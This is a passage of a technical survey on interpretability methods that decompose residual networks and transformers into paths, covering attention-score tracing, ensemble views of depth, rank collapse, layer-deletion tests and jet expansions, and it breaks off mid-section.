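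The effects of removing a head's contributions to the query and the key separately may not add up to the effect of removing both. Suppose a query of 2 and a key of 3 give a score of 6, and an earlier head supplied 1 of the query and 2 of the key. Removing its part of the query lowers the score by 3, and removing its part of the key lowers it by 4. Removing both lowers it by 5 rather than 7, because the product of the two parts, 1 × 2 = 2, is included in both of the separate drops.

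*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* applies this kind of separation to small models with two attention blocks and two MLPs. The models learned to predict sequences made up of ten possible states. Each sequence followed one of a fixed set of rules, which gave the probability of the next state based only on the current one. The researchers gave queries and keys their own edges and separated the values that reach the second attention block from different sources, increasing the number of edges from 15 to 23. They then replaced the vector on one edge at a time with its average over 512 sequences and measured how much the predictions changed. Edges with a normalized effect above 0.25 formed a first version of each circuit. They tested these circuits by ablating all the other edges together, then added or removed one or two edges in three of the four circuits.

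In two of the circuits, the first attention block attends to the previous state, but later layers use this information differently. A model trained on many rules forms an induction circuit, in which the information helps determine where the second attention block attends. A model trained on few rules memorizes them. Its second attention block spreads its attention widely and averages what the first MLP has computed about neighbouring pairs of states, and the second MLP uses the average to work out which rule applies. In this circuit, the information travels through values, along a path of length 4. Ablating the whole first attention block would disturb both circuits without showing this difference.

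The induction circuit in the full model is longer than the minimum because its keys come mainly through the first MLP. The researchers therefore also trained a reduced model without MLPs, whose second-layer score is the sum of the four terms in the table above. During training, only the term comparing the current state with the state before the attended one grew, while the other three stayed at zero. In the trained model, the output comes from the path through the second layer alone, so the behaviour has length 1 in the logits but still needs both layers. Attending to the previous state and matching it are of little use without each other, and the loss stayed on a plateau for a long time before dropping abruptly.

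### Tracing attention scores in GPT-2

In a full-sized language model, most earlier heads write at least a little into every later head's queries or keys, so a plain list of contributors is too long to be useful. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, found a way to shorten it for GPT-2 small. They used singular value decomposition, which splits each head's W_QK into 64 parts. Each part pairs one direction in the query-side stream, u_k, with one in the key-side stream, v_k:

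score = Σ_k (x_i · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x_j)

where σ_k is the strength of the pair. Franco and Crovella discarded the largest set of terms that summed to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. A previous-token head relied mainly on one direction, while a head that detects repeated tokens used many, which makes sense if it has to compare whole token identities.

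Franco and Crovella then traced the model's attention on 256 prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They started at three heads known to copy the right name. They followed a head back only where it put more than half its attention on one token, and kept the smallest set of earlier heads that supplied at least 70% of the contribution. They compared the heads on the most frequent edges with a circuit that other researchers had mapped by patching. Of the traced heads, 52% belonged to that circuit, and the trace recovered 69% of the circuit's heads.

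The trace may be right even where it disagrees with the earlier circuit, since patching can miss alternative routes. Franco and Crovella therefore tested edges directly, by removing the small part of an earlier head's output that a later head's score depended on. Almost every removal made the model worse at the task, and doubling the same part generally made it better. However, the trace leaves out the MLPs and divides up the score without accounting for softmax.

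### Pairs of features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

A direction found by singular value decomposition doesn't come with a meaning. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) instead split scores into contributions from features, which are learned directions in the stream that researchers can often describe in words. They found the features with sparse autoencoders, networks trained to reconstruct the stream as a sum of a few such directions. Each score is the sum of one term for every pair of a query-side feature and a key-side feature, plus terms for biases and what the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

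The method addresses a limitation of Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which held attention patterns fixed. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The earlier graph showed a strong direct edge from the first "Sally" to the prediction. This edge is the length-1 path that copies the name, but the graph did not show why attention heads attended to the first "Sally".

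Kamath and colleagues found two steps behind that edge. First, some heads copied information about "Aunt" to the "Sally" position, mainly because query features for first names matched key features for titles that precede names. Then, at the second "Aunt", other heads attended to "Sally", partly because it was a name and partly because it was an aunt or uncle's name. To test the second step, they reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features in the keys of the relevant heads, roughly 3–10% of all heads, and left the values unchanged. The model then predicted generic aunt names instead of "Sally". When they also froze the attention of all other heads, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally compensate for the change.

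In another case, the information that heads moved explained little about the model's answer. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether the colour of a banana is yellow, and "No" when asked whether it is red. Features at "banana" contributed to both answers, but the differences between the two sets of features didn't clearly explain why the answers differed. Different heads carried the information, with one group attending to "banana" when the colour fits the fruit and another when it doesn't. Replacing yellow with red in these heads' queries flipped the answer from "Yes" to "No".

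Two features many layers apart can be connected by exponentially many chains of heads, so Kamath and colleagues had to limit path length to find out which heads carry an edge. They placed features at every layer, which makes each edge cross only one attention layer and a longer chain appear as several edges. The drawback is that edges through MLPs are no longer linear, and may hold only for the prompt being studied.

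The method also explains only the attention scores. Explaining a large score at "Sally" doesn't show why the other tokens received less attention. The researchers can compute the contributions at every position, including negative ones, but must still search by hand for those that lowered another token's score.

### Including softmax in the trace

Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, measure each path's effect on the attention weight itself. Their method, ACC++, builds on the decomposition into singular directions. It considers each earlier component's output along each direction separately and estimates how much each of these signals contributes to the weight on a chosen token s:

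contribution = ∫₀¹ p_s(t) · (c_s − Σ_j p_j(t) · c_j) dt

Here c_j is the amount the signal adds to the score of position j, and p_j(t) is the weight on position j when all the scores are multiplied by t. The subtraction accounts for the competition, because a signal counts only to the extent that it adds more to the score of s than its weighted average addition over all positions. Letting t run from 0 to 1 avoids the problem with nearly saturated weights. In the "Humpty" example, the formula gives the match's true effect of 0.70, whereas the gradient gave 0.20.

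ACC++ then removes signals in order of contribution, largest first, until the weight on s falls below a threshold, which is 2.5 times an equal share for the name prompts. It does this once for queries and once for keys. For keys, it removes each signal from every position the head can attend to, so the other positions' scores change too. The removed signals become edges of a graph, and ACC++ repeats the procedure from the heads that wrote them.

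The graphs are much smaller than those of the group's previous method, which combined components and directions less precisely and used a linear approximation of attention. On the name prompts, the average graph for Google's Gemma-2 2B shrank from 688 nodes and 7,086 edges to 87 nodes and 215 edges. For GPT-2 small, it shrank from 205 nodes and 639 edges to 85 nodes and 154 edges. The smaller sets were still enough to push the chosen weights below the threshold, so the head's attention didn't depend on much of what the older graphs included. The procedure doesn't guarantee the smallest possible set, and the threshold is a rule of thumb.

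Franco and colleagues also had a language model describe the signals. They counted a signal as interpretable if its description fit the signal's strongest examples significantly more often than random ones, which is a fairly low bar. By this criterion, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma-2 2B.

One copying path may depend on different computations in different prompts. In GPT-2 small, head 9 of layer 9 (counting from 0) copies the right name whether it comes first or second. In "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four earlier heads mark "Kelly" as the second item in a pair, and another head adds a matching signal to the query at "to". When the right name comes first, that cue doesn't help, and the copying head receives more general signals about parallel structure. The copying path has length 1 in both cases, but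 averaging over both kinds of prompt would mix two ways of choosing what to copy.

The underlying computation can still be longer than these graphs show, because their edges cover queries and keys but not values. The trace also stops at any MLP it reaches, so it doesn't show which earlier components caused the MLP's output.

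## Sampling paths of one length and testing them alone

Another way to compare path lengths is to sample single paths at random and measure each one separately. Veit and colleagues measured gradients in an image network, and Dong and colleagues measured outputs in small transformers. Both groups concluded that the network behaves like an ensemble of shallow networks. An ensemble combines the predictions of several models by voting or averaging, so losing one model does little harm.

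### Gradients in an image network

The network that Veit and colleagues studied has 110 layers in 54 residual modules and classifies small photographs. It has 2^54 paths, about 18 quadrillion, and their lengths follow a binomial distribution centred on 27. To measure the gradient along a path of length k, the researchers took these steps:

1. Run a batch of images forward through the whole network.
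2. Choose k of the 54 modules at random.
3. Send the gradient backwards, through the module itself at the k chosen places and through the skip connection everywhere else.
4. Record the size of the gradient that reaches the input.

They took 1,000 such measurements for each length. The gradient shrank roughly exponentially with the number of modules on the path. They multiplied the average gradient size at each length by the number of paths of that length, and found that almost all of the total gradient came from paths of 5 to 17 modules (10 to 34 layers), which make up only 0.45% of all paths.

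A simple calculation gives nearly the same range. If each module shrinks the gradient to a quarter of its size, the total for length k is proportional to C(54, k) · (1/4)^k. This peaks at lengths 10 and 11, and lengths 5 to 17 account for 98% of the sum. The number of paths keeps rising up to length 27, but after length 11 the gradient per path shrinks faster than the number of paths grows.

Veit and colleagues also trained a new network with only 23 randomly chosen modules active in each batch, so that path lengths during training centred on 11.5. Its error rate was 5.96%, compared with 6.10% for the ordinary network, which is not a significant difference. Long paths were therefore not necessary for training, though they may still contribute to the output of a finished network, where every module is active.

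A gradient measures how much the loss would change if the input changed slightly, whereas a path's forward contribution is the amount it adds to the output. For example, a module that writes 5 for every input contributes 5 but has a gradient of zero. The gradient at each module also depends on what that module read in step 1, when the whole network was running, so the gradient along even a sampled path of length 5 reflects the activity of modules that the path skips.

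Multiplying an average size by the number of paths is also a problem because it treats all the gradients as pointing in the same direction. If they pointed in unrelated directions, their sum would grow only with the square root of the number of paths. In the quarter-per-module example, the peak would then move from length 10 or 11 to length 3.

Everett (2026), in *Transforming Rank*, avoids this problem by adding up the paths of each length before measuring their size. The object of study is the Jacobian, the table of derivatives of every output number with respect to every input number. For a network whose blocks each add β times their output to the stream, the chain rule gives

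Jacobian = (I + βJ_L) ··· (I + βJ_1)

where J_l holds the derivatives of block l. Multiplying out gives exact terms for every path length, even when the blocks are nonlinear, because derivatives combine linearly. In an untrained network of 48 MLP blocks without attention, short paths made up most of the Jacobian's size. The average path length depended only on β · α², where α is the scale of the initial weights and each block has two weight matrices. Halving the initial weights thus shortens the typical path as much as dividing β by four. Everett describes this as a trade-off, since a network that relies mostly on its skip connections preserves the gradient well but makes less use of layers that build on one another. The result is for networks before training, so it describes where training starts and leaves open which paths a trained model uses.

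### Deleting and reordering modules

Veit and colleagues also tested forward behaviour by deleting individual modules from the trained network while keeping their skip connections. Deleting any one module barely changed the error rate, except at the few modules that reduce the image's resolution. Deleting any layer of VGG, an older type of network without skip connections, reduced its accuracy to chance because it broke the only path from input to output. Deleting a residual module leaves half of the paths intact.

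With ten modules gone, the error rate was still only about 20%. This leaves 2^44 paths, about a thousandth of the original number. The losses are heaviest among the long paths, because a path survives only if it avoids every deleted module. For a path of length x in a network of n modules, the chance of surviving d deletions is C(n − d, x) / C(n, x). With ten of the 54 modules deleted, this works out as follows:

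| Path length | Share of paths that survive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 81% |
| 5 | 34% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 17 | 1.5% |
| 27 | 0.04% |

After 20 deletions, only 0.5% of the paths of length 10 remain, and performance drops severely. Veit and colleagues take this pattern as evidence that short paths are important.

In another test, they swapped randomly chosen pairs of modules. The error rate rose smoothly with the amount of reordering, although swapping creates paths that never existed during training. They had expected placing late transformations before early ones to do more damage.

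These tests show that the network doesn't depend heavily on any one module or on the modules' exact order. They don't isolate path length, because every deletion removes short and long paths together and changes the input to all later modules. A network with several long paths that do the same job could pass these tests.

### Why attention alone makes tokens alike

Dong and colleagues arrived at short paths from a theorem about attention. In their version of the path expansion, the stream is a matrix X with one row per token, and a path through one head per layer contributes

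(P_L ··· P_1) · X · (W_1 ··· W_L)

where P is a head's attention table and W is its OV matrix. Every path is thus a deep network with a single head per layer. Without skip connections, all paths have the full length L.

The theorem is about how quickly such a network makes all tokens the same. Subtract from every row of X the one common row that fits them best, and call the size of what is left the spread, r. If the spread is zero, all the rows are identical and the matrix has rank one at most. For L layers of H heads without skip connections or MLPs, the theorem states that

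output spread ≤ c^((3^L − 1)/2) · r^(3^L), with c = 4βH/√d

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and β is an upper limit on the size of the heads' weights (a different β from Everett's). The exponent 3^L grows exponentially with depth, so the collapse is "doubly exponential".

The proof follows the spread through one layer:

1. Write X as the common row plus the differences R between tokens.
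2. Expand the attention scores. One part of the result adds the same amount to every position a token could attend to, and softmax ignores it. Another part is the same for all attending tokens. Only a term that contains R twice can make two tokens attend differently.
3. When R is small, all tokens therefore have nearly the same attention weights, with differences of order R².
4. Each token receives a weighted average of the rows. The shared part of the weights gives every token the same average, so the averages differ only by about R² times R.

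After one layer, a spread of r is therefore at most c · r³. With c = 1 and a starting spread of 0.5, the limit is 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and 0.000000007 after three. The theorem guarantees a collapse only if c · r² is below 1. With a starting spread of 2, for example, the limit after one layer is 8. Dong and colleagues still saw collapse far outside the guaranteed range. When they removed the skip connections from the language models BERT, Albert and XLNet, the tokens quickly became alike in all three.

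Skip connections can prevent the collapse because the path of length 0 carries the original differences to the output. MLPs can slow it by stretching the differences that remain. Dong and colleagues showed that some networks with skip connections keep their full spread at any depth, but left a general guarantee as an open problem. Joseph et al. (2025), in *Lambda-Skip Connections*, later proved a sufficient condition for avoiding collapse. But *Rank, Head-Channel Non-Identifiability, and Symmetry Breaking* (2026) cites a proof that skip connections can fail unless the weights are also large.

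Dong and colleagues also claimed that layer normalization plays no role in the collapse. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) refuted this, though it found that collapse still happens for some weight matrices. It also proved that collapse is slower when attention is limited to nearby or selected positions.

### From the theorem to long paths

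Dong and colleagues infer from the theorem that a transformer with skip connections relies heavily on its short paths, because the spread falls quickly as paths get longer. This inference is weaker than the theorem. The cubic rate depends on the stream itself becoming uniform, which makes each layer's attention weights more uniform than the previous layer's. In a model with skip connections, the heads on a long path compute their weights from the full stream, which still contains the differences between tokens.

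Suppose every head gives 0.9 of a token's attention to itself and 0.1 to the only other token. Each head then preserves 0.8 of the difference between the two tokens, before its weight matrix acts. Six such heads in sequence preserve 0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26 of the difference, so it shrinks with path length, but not doubly exponentially. A chain of six heads that each attend only to the previous token wouldn't blur the tokens at all, and would copy information from six positions back. How much information a long path can carry therefore depends on the attention patterns a model has learned, and Dong and colleagues tested this by experiment.

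### The path test

The experiments used small transformers trained on three tasks. In the first, the model memorized a random label, 0 or 1, for each token in 500 English sentences. In the second, it sorted eight letters into alphabetical order. In the third, it received ten points in a plane and marked those on the convex hull, the smallest convex shape that contains all ten.

The researchers trained the model as usual, with all the heads together. They then drew a random set of paths of one length, computed each path's output from the formula above, and added up the outputs. They normalized the sum and used it alone to make the model's predictions. They repeated this five times for each of several set sizes.

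| Task | Layers | Heads per layer | Stream width | Paths of length 1 | Paths of length 6 | Accuracy from length 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing labels | 6 | 2 | 250 | 12 | 64 | above 0.8 |
| Sorting letters | 6 | 2 | 48 | 12 | 64 | above 0.6 |
| Convex hull | 6 | 3 | 84 | 18 | 729 | above 0.65 |

Accuracy fell as paths got longer, and the longest did little better than guessing. The path of length 0 was useless too, probably because it can't combine information from different tokens. On the convex hull task, the gap between short and long paths was smaller, but results for long paths varied much more between samples. Dong and colleagues report the same trend in models of other sizes and conclude that the transformer "relies almost exclusively on short paths".

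The experiment supports a narrower conclusion, that a few short paths predict fairly well by themselves and a few long ones don't. Sampling favours short paths because there are fewer of them. Suppose a single path at each length carries all the useful information. A random sample of ten paths would include it 83% of the time at length 1, where the model has 12 paths, but only 4% of the time at length 4, where it has 240. The models with two heads per layer have just 729 paths, so adding up every path of each length would be feasible instead of sampling.

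The short paths also depend on the rest of the model. The test uses attention weights from the complete model, so an induction head would count as a length-1 success even though it relies on an earlier head. The accuracies above 0.6 and 0.8 measure how well one step of copying works when the complete model computes the attention weights.

Long paths may also be useful only in combination with short ones. In this made-up example, a model chooses between two answers, and each number is the right answer's lead over the wrong one:

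| Case | Lead from short paths | Lead from long paths | Total lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | −1 | 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The long paths alone are right in two of the four cases, no better than chance, and the short paths alone are right in three. Together they are right in all four, because the long paths correct the one case the short paths get wrong. Testing each length separately would miss this. A better test would remove one length from the full sum, or add the lengths one at a time, as Elhage and colleagues did when they measured the loss. The longest paths helped little in their two-layer language model, but that is only one shallow model.

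The word "ensemble" can also mislead here, because the members of an ordinary ensemble are separate models, while paths share heads. In a model with six layers of two heads, each head lies on 243 of the 729 paths, so training can't improve one path without changing many others. Dherin and Munn (2025), in *On residual network depth*, derive a formula for the implicit ensemble in a residual network and make the same point about shared weights. In their formula, each member that involves two modules combines the first module's output with a linear approximation of the second, rather than running one module after the other.

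### Evidence from language models

Nobody seems to have repeated the path test of Dong and colleagues on a pretrained language model. Sampling would be much harder because long paths are so numerous. In a model the size of GPT-2 small, a sample of 1,000 could include all 144 head-only paths of length 1, but only one in nine billion of the paths of length 12. Researchers have instead applied Veit and colleagues' tests, which delete and reorder parts of the network, to language models.

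*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) describes its deletion test as probably the first such test on a transformer. Only the first layer was crucial, and deleting any other made the model's predictions almost imperceptibly worse. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in several families of models, including GPT-2 and Pythia. Any change to the first layer was catastrophic, but the models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy after changes to other layers. Swapping two middle layers did less harm than deleting one. Lad and colleagues hypothesise that training forms ensembles of shallow subnetworks in language models too.

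In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, deleting one layer removes 12 out of every 13 head-only paths. It leaves 92% of those of length 1 but none of length 12. A model that still performs well after this deletion doesn't need most of its paths to be intact. However, self-repair by later layers could produce the same result.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing path length in *Transformer Layers as Painters*. They ran a group of middle layers of Llama 2 side by side, gave each the same input, and passed the average of their outputs to the later layers. No path could go through more than one layer of the group. Performance declined gradually on most benchmarks as the group grew, but fell sharply on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. When they fed the average back through the same group, for three rounds in all, performance improved substantially. The extra rounds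 restore paths through up to three of the layers in sequence, so some of the loss probably came from cutting those paths.

Averaging also weakens the short paths, so the comparison isn't clean. With ten layers in the group, each layer's own update shrinks to a tenth of its size. Still, this forward test on a large pretrained model suggests that the importance of long paths depends on the task. Sun and colleagues found that skipping layers or reversing their order also hurt performance more on mathematics and reasoning than on other tasks. They suggest that these tasks need steps in a particular order, though some of the errors in the word problems may be simple arithmetic mistakes.

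Liu, Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) give the most direct recent support for the ensemble view in *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*. They argue that most layers make similar small updates whose errors differ and partly cancel. Averaging n independent estimates divides the expected squared error by n, so the part of the loss that depends on depth should be proportional to 1/depth. They fitted about 200 data points from the Chinchilla family of language models and found that this part of the loss falls as 1/depth^(1.2 ± 0.3). In small residual networks that they trained to imitate a deeper network with unrelated weights in each layer, the exponent was close to 1.

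These measurements concern layers, not paths. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that other mechanisms could produce the same scaling. Layers may also form groups with different functions, with averaging within each group but one group building on another. A model could then contain many redundant layers and still need paths through several groups. The strongest evidence against treating layers as independent comes from Kim and Lim, who measured how much layers compute only in combination and found that this amount grows during training.

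Gradient-based training can build sequential computation across many layers despite the skip connections, at least when the task requires it. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a 24-layer model, with one head per layer and no MLPs, that learned to follow a chain of retrievals. The paper works out the model's circuits by hand and tracks when each attention step appeared in training.

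Researchers can also remove the short paths before training starts. *Cutting the Skip* (2025) presents a way to train transformers without skip connections, using a special initialization to replace their stabilizing effect. Every path in such a model passes through every layer, so a transformer can work without short paths. The paper's motivation is that skip connections help training but may hide the benefits of depth. If so, ordinary models rely on short paths partly because of how they are built and trained, and other designs could make more use of long ones.

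## Why nonlinear layers have no unique sum over paths, and expansions that approximate one

Return to the two-layer example in which layer 1 writes what it reads and layer 2 writes the square of what it reads. With an input of 1, layer 2 receives 1 along each of two paths and writes 4. An analyst could divide the 4 between the two paths in several ways:

| Rule | Credit to the input | Credit to layer 1's output | Sum |
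|---|---|---|---|
| Feed layer 2 each path alone | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Remove each path in turn | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Add the input first, then layer 1's output | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Add layer 1's output first, then the input | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Average the two orders | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Feeding in each path alone leaves 2 of the output unassigned. Removing either path lowers the output by 3, so adding the two effects counts that 2 twice. The 2 is the middle term of the square, which depends on both paths. Adding the paths one at a time gives the right total but assigns the 2 to whichever path is added last. Kim and Lim's inclusion-exclusion over layers always assigns it to the pair of layers, as in the third row. Nothing in the model makes one rule correct. A linear layer has no middle term, so all five rows would agree, which is why the expansion with frozen attention has only one answer.

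MLPs also have no unique sum over paths. Many use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. Suppose a neuron outputs ReLU(x − 1.5), where x is the sum of two paths that each contribute 1. Either path alone produces 0, but together they produce 0.5. Measuring what each path produces alone would credit both with 0, while measuring how much the output drops when only that path is removed would credit each with the full 0.5.

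Everett and *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* split derivatives into contributions from each path. These contributions add up exactly to the derivative, but they aren't shares of the output. In the squaring example, the two layers have slopes of 1 and 4, so the four paths contribute 1, 1, 4 and 4 to the derivative. Multiplying their sum by the input of 1 gives 10, while the model's output is 6.

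### Jet expansions

Chen and colleagues proposed a way to write a nonlinear network as a sum of paths plus an explicit remainder. A fuller account is by Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Computation with Jets*. The method uses Taylor series, which approximate a function from its value and derivatives at one base point. A jet of order k is such a series cut off after the k-th derivative. For the square function with base point 1, evaluated at 2, the orders give:

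- order 0: 1, the value at the base point
- order 1: 1 + 2 = 3, adding the slope
- order 2: 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, adding the curvature

When a layer f reads the sum of two paths, x₁ + x₂, the expansion uses each path's value as a base point:

f(x₁ + x₂) = w₁ · J(x₁) + w₂ · J(x₂) + remainder

Here J(x₁) is the jet of f with base point x₁, evaluated at the full sum x₁ + x₂. The weights w₁ and w₂ are at least zero and add up to one. The derivation is short:

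1. Because the weights add up to one, f(x₁ + x₂) equals w₁ · f(x₁ + x₂) + w₂ · f(x₁ + x₂).
2. Replace each copy of f with a Taylor series around a different path's value.
3. Cut off both series at order k and put everything left over into the remainder.

With equal weights, the squaring example gives these numbers:

| Order | Value of each series | Credit to each path | Sum | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
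| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 0 |

At order 2 the remainder is zero, and each path receives half of the total regardless of what it carries. If layer 1 wrote 3 instead of 1, layer 2 would read 4 and write 16. Both series would reach 16 at order 2, so each path would get 8, although the paths alone would produce 1 and 9. This happens because every series in the derivation approximates the same total, so once the series are accurate, the weights alone determine the split.

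This happens even in a linear layer, where the correct split is obvious. Suppose a layer multiplies its input by −0.5, and two paths contribute 1 and 2 to that input. Their true contributions to the output are −0.5 and −1, but a first-order expansion with equal weights assigns −0.75 to each. Chen and colleagues note that the method recovers the exact linear sum only after the terms are reorganized.

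A first-order expansion of a ReLU can be exact without being unique. If two paths contribute 3 and −1 to the ReLU's input, the output is 2. The first-order series around 3 gives 3 − 1 = 2 and the one around −1 gives 0, so putting all the weight on the positive path leaves no remainder. If the paths contribute 3 and 1, both series give the correct output of 4, so any weights leave no remainder. Chen and colleagues prove that a network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs has an exact first-order expansion, but the weights that make it exact depend on the input.

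### From two blocks to a whole model

In this method a block is one attention block or one MLP, so path lengths match the count of components, with all the heads in an attention block taken together. For a model with two blocks, the expansion goes like this:

1. Block 2 reads the embedding plus block 1's output. Expand block 2 around each of these, which splits its output into two terms.
2. The decoder, meaning the final normalization and the unembedding, now reads four terms: the embedding, block 1's output and the two parts of block 2's output. Expand the decoder around each of the four.
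3. The results are four functions from input to logits, one for each path. Subtract their sum from the model's actual logits to get the remainder.

The general algorithm takes a block, a set of base points and an order, and returns the expanded terms and the remainder. The terms can serve as base points for the next block. Applying the algorithm to every block with equal weights produces 2^L paths for L blocks.

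We would learn little about the model by grouping these paths by length and adding them up. If the order were high enough for the decoder's series to be accurate, every path would receive 1/2^L of the logits, so paths of length n would together receive C(L, n)/2^L in every model with L blocks. With 24 blocks, paths of length 12 would always receive about 16%. At order 0, the terms do depend on what each path carries, but they omit all interactions between paths.

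The analyst can instead fit the weights to make the remainder small on a particular input. This improves the match with the model's output, but a path's weight then measures how useful its series is for approximating the total. A path can get a large weight because its value is close to the full stream, where a Taylor series is most accurate.

Raising the order of a Taylor expansion doesn't always improve the approximation, because the distance from a path's value to the full stream is fixed and the series may not converge that far away. For example, layer normalization involves a division, and the Taylor series for 1/x around 1 diverges at x = 3. It gives 1, −1, 3 and −5 at orders 0 to 3, while the true value is 1/3.

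Chen and colleagues acknowledge that expansions aren't unique, that remainders need not vanish as the order rises, and that the user has to choose the order and weights. They present the method as a way of rewriting a network's computation and don't guarantee that the chosen paths approximate it.

Chen and colleagues also show that the gradient paths sampled by Veit and colleagues are exactly the derivative part of a first-order expansion, so the paths are pieces of one derivative rather than independent computations.

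### The logit lens as a special case

The logit lens applies the model's final normalization and unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to show which token the model would predict if it stopped there. The forum post *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2* credits the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist with introducing the method in 2020. The post explains that the method relies on each layer adding to the stream without replacing it, so early and late streams share the same space.

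In jet terms, the logit lens is an order-0 expansion of the decoder with the intermediate stream as its only base point. Because it is order 0, it ignores the difference between the base point and the point of interest, and that difference is everything the later layers add. In the squaring example, the lens gives 2 after layer 1, the final output is 6, and the remainder is the 4 that layer 2 adds.

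The lens cuts the model by layer, not by path length. Applied after layer 10, it includes every path that stays within the first ten layers, with lengths from 0 to 20, but leaves out a path of length 1 through layer 11. A prediction that appears only late in the model may therefore depend on short paths through late layers, which the lens can't distinguish from long ones.

Chen and colleagues extend the lens in two ways. Their iterative lens keeps the intermediate stream as the base point but uses a higher-order expansion. Their joint lens uses the output of every block as a separate base point and fits the weights. They tried both on GPT-2, GPT-2 Large and GPT-Neo 2.7B, where the ordinary logit lens works badly on GPT-Neo. For the text "new simple neural architecture, the Transformer", the ordinary lens gave "Supporters" at almost every position through most of GPT-Neo's 32 layers. The first-order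 iterative lens gave the model's final prediction at five of the eight positions after one layer.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the higher order may capture the indirect influence of early layers. But a first-order series must also be evaluated at a point, which is the model's final stream. The decoder is linear apart from normalization, so most of the final stream passes directly into the result. The early agreement therefore doesn't show that the first layer already determined the prediction.

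The researchers measured the remainder by comparing the expansion's logits with the model's using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. The average similarity over 100 sentences was often between 0.85 and 1. They left out the second-order iterative lens for GPT-2 Large because its similarity was low, an example of a higher order giving a worse match.

A high cosine similarity can hide large differences in prediction. The logits (101, 100) and (100, 101) favour different tokens but have a similarity of 0.99995, because the large number they share dominates the comparison. Three of the published joint lenses, all for the same eight-token text, show how much this matters:

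| Model | Order | Cosine similarity | Top predictions that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo 2.7B | 1 | 0.993 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 1 | 0.994 | 6 of 8 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0 | 0.980 | 4 of 8 |

### Reading word pairs from short paths

Jet expansions also let researchers study a few short paths without input text. A path that avoids attention depends only on the current token, so a researcher can run it on every token in the vocabulary and record which next tokens it promotes. Chen and colleagues call each pair of current and promoted tokens a jet bigram. They extracted jet bigrams from the direct path and from paths of length 1 through a single MLP, using order-0 expansions. Paths through one attention head give trigrams, in which two tokens together promote a third.

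The bigrams are often recognizable. In the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo, one early MLP promotes "-ing" after the current token. The top pairs in Llama 2 include "more than", while those in a version trained further on code include "**kwargs", which is common in Python. During OLMo's training, the top 1,000 pairs kept moving towards their final state long after the loss had nearly levelled off.

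The researchers checked the role they had assigned to each component by removing it and measuring the logit of the token it was supposed to promote. The logit fell by between 0.58 and 14.61 for nine MLPs in OLMo and Llama 2, but only by between 0.0001 and 0.157 for four heads in OLMo's first attention block. The researchers attribute the variation to other components doing the same job and to having examined only some of the paths through each component.

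These ablations test more than the bigrams, because removing an MLP removes every path through it, while the bigram comes from a single path of length 1. The drops support the claim that the MLP promotes the token, but the effect could come through longer paths. The bigram path also gives the MLP only an embedding as input. An MLP in layer 19 never receives such an input in normal use, so it may respond differently in a full run.

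The same limit affects the paper's result on toxicity. Llama 2's chat version, which its developers had trained to avoid toxic output, scored 0 on a standard toxicity test, compared with 21.25 for the original. Yet the total bigram probability of a list of toxic pairs barely changed, from 0.03445 to 0.03377. With the most provocative prompts, the chat model still produced toxic text 84% of the time, compared with 88% for the original. Chen and colleagues conclude that the training masks toxic associations without erasing them. The bigrams support the more specific claim that the shortest paths stay almost the same and the change in behaviour comes from paths that use context.

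They expect large remainders here, since a model does far more than predict each token from the one before it. A bigram can still be correct when the remainder is large, but we then don't know how much it matters to the model's actual predictions.

### An expansion in powers of the layer scale

Dherin and Munn avoid choosing weights by using a single base point, the embedded input z. They multiply each block's output by a number λ and sort the result by powers of λ. For a network with blocks F₁ to F_n, their Residual Expansion Theorem gives

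output = z + λ · Σ F_i(z) + λ² · Σ F_j′(z) · F_i(z) + terms with λ³ and higher

The λ² sum runs over all pairs in which block i comes before block j, and F_j′(z) is the derivative of block j at the embedded input. In the squaring example, the full expansion is

1 + 2λ + 2λ² + λ³

At λ = 1 the terms are 1, 2, 2 and 1, which add up to the correct output of 6. The 2 that belonged to neither path is now the whole λ² term. The 1 that layer 2 would write if it read only layer 1's output is the λ³ term, although the model has just two layers. So with nonlinear layers, the power of λ doesn't equal the path length. Terms beyond λ² contain higher derivatives, and Dherin and Munn describe these terms as much harder to interpret.

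The paper claims that making a network deeper is mathematically equivalent to enlarging an ensemble, and bases this on a count of terms. A network with n blocks has n terms with λ, about n²/2 with λ², and roughly n^k/k! with λ^k. With λ = 1, the sum of these terms can become enormous, which the paper gives as the reason deep networks have needed normalization. Setting λ = 1/n turns the sums into something like averages and keeps them small.

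They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using image networks of up to 1,000 blocks:

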